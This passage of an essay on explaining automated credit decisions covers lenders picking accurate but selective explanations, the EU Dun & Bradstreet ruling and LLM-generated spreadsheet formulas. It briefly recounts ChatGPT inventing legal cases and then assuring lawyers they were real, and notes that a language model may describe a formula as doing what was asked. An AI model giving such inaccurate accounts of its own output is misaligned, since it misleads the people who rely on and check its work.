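### Explainers with a reason to mislead

So far the bank has been trying to help. In a talk that Jessica Hullman reported, computer scientist Ulrike von Luxburg distinguished cooperative settings, where the giver and receiver of an explanation both want it to be accurate, from adversarial ones, where their interests conflict. A lender may not want applicants to know the real reason for a refusal, because they could then make the smallest change that gets them approved.

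That worry is sometimes fair. If an applicant stops shopping around for credit only because the model counts inquiries, her score will improve even though she is no more able to repay. If she pays off debts instead, the lender benefits too. But a lender may also want to hide a factor because it is embarrassing or illegal.

Suppose the third factor in the example is a listed postcode instead of a card balance. A bank that doesn't want to mention the postcode can choose the favourable profile and send an accurate notice that gives two reasons, credit history and missed payments. An auditor who recalculated the shares would find every number correct, even though the postcode would have come first if the bank had compared the applicant with people who only just qualified.

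Von Luxburg objects to explanations in adversarial settings because they leave too many choices open. Different methods give different explanations of the same output, and one method can give different explanations after a slight change to the model. A company can therefore produce an explanation that is faithful by some definition but conceals what matters. Martens and colleagues add that repeating the calculation with another random seed can change which features approximate SHAP values pick out as "important", so a lender could repeat it until it liked the result. Shanklin and colleagues cite *Post-Hoc Explanations Fail to Achieve their Purpose in Adversarial Contexts* (Bordt, Finck and colleagues, 2022) for the related point that this ambiguity lets providers select explanations that are hard to contest.

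Laws guaranteeing a right to an explanation are useful against false explanations, so Hullman goes too far in concluding that they miss the point. Such a law forbids the letter about Dana's job, which no choice of reference could make true, and anyone with access to the model could prove the bank wrong in minutes. The law is much weaker against notices that are accurate but selective. Regulators could limit the selection by making lenders fix the reference and the method before they see any application, and by testing the models directly. Dana can do neither, so the law deters lenders only if someone else has access to the model.

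Even a cooperative explainer struggles with large models. Von Luxburg presented a result about an extension of Shapley values that includes the joint effects of up to n features. The extension describes a model exactly if n is at least the size of the largest group of features that act together. But a model with 30 features has more than a billion possible groups, and nobody can read an explanation that long, so the guarantee helps mainly with models simple enough to understand without it.

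### The European Court's standard

European law requires a different kind of account. In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (C-203/22), the Court of Justice of the European Union ruled on 27 February 2025 that the company behind an automated credit assessment must explain to the person assessed "the procedure and principles actually applied". SmarterArticles' *The Hollow Explanation* (2026) describes how the case began, when a mobile phone company refused a customer a contract worth ten euros a month because of such an assessment and she asked for its basis. The explanation must let her understand what information about her was used and how. Handing over the algorithm or listing every step of the calculation doesn't meet this requirement.

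The American and European rules both contain the word "actually", and the letter about Dana's job would fail under either. An American notice gives only the principal reasons and need not say how they affected the decision. The European description has to cover how the company used the data, so Dana should learn that living in a listed postcode counted against her, but the Court's wording doesn't require a ranking.

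This makes it harder to hide a factor by leaving it off a short list. A Colorado law will have a similar effect from 1 January 2027. Crosman (2026), in *What Colorado's amended AI law means for banks*, reports that banks will have to show customers all the data that AI used to refuse them a loan, and let them correct mistakes. But a company can then bury the important factor in a long list. Martens and colleagues count it as a separate kind of failure when an explanation cites every available feature, though most had no effect on the decision.

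A faithful explanation can expose a wrong entry or an unlawful factor, which gives a customer grounds to contest the decision. SmarterArticles doubts that the European ruling achieves much, partly because three German researchers showed that the most popular explanation methods cannot reveal whether a decision was wrong. But those methods explain the model, not whether the customer will pay her phone bill.

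### Faults in a model and faults in its work

Developers looking for a fault also need a true explanation of the model, but they will discover that an explanation was false when the fault continues after the repair. An auditor who accepts a false explanation approves the model and may never learn of the mistake. Auditors also need more than explanations of individual outputs. A hundred accurate notices about debts don't establish what the model would do with a hundred applicants from another part of town, so an auditor has to test the model on those applicants or examine the formula.

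People who use a model's work often don't need to know how the model produced it. In *Large Language Models Cannot Explain Themselves*, Sarkar considers a system that writes spreadsheet formulas from requests in ordinary language. He thinks explaining what the formula does is far more important than explaining how the model wrote it.

Suppose someone keeps her invoice amounts in column B and whether each is paid in column C. She asks a model for the average of the paid ones, and it returns AVERAGE(B2:B50). If she reads that this formula averages every amount in rows 2 to 50, regardless of column C, she can tell at once that the formula is wrong. A perfect account of the model's internal activity would take her much longer to read and might never mention the unpaid invoices.

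The formula is a small program, and the explanation must still be faithful to what it computes, though not to how the language model produced it. The language model's own description is therefore not something to rely on, because the model might describe the formula as averaging the paid invoices just because that was the request. Sarkar mentions tools that avoid this by using a separate, deterministic process to describe the output, and such a description would change if the formula changed. The language model's mechanism matters again to a developer who wants to know why the system keeps ignoring conditions.

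Other checks depend on facts outside any program. Sarkar recalls the New York lawyers who filed a brief citing cases that ChatGPT had invented. They had tried to verify the cases by asking ChatGPT, which replied that the cases were real and could be found in legal databases. The lawyers could have caught the error by searching one of those databases, without any explanation of how ChatGPT works.

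Martens and colleagues make a similar distinction for credit, between asking why the system refused someone and asking why she is not creditworthy. The right subject for an explanation therefore varies with the use:

| Use | What the explanation has to be true of |
|---|---|
| Correcting an error in a credit record | The entries that the lender's decision depended on |
| Planning a new application | How the output would change if the applicant changed something |
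| Deterring discrimination | The lender's principal reasons, including any it would prefer to hide |
| Finding a fault in a model | The part of the computation that led to the wrong output |
| Auditing a model | What the model does across many people, and sometimes how |
| Checking a generated formula | What the formula computes |
| Checking a legal citation | The court records |
| Learning why someone is a poor credit risk | The person's circumstances and what causes people to default |
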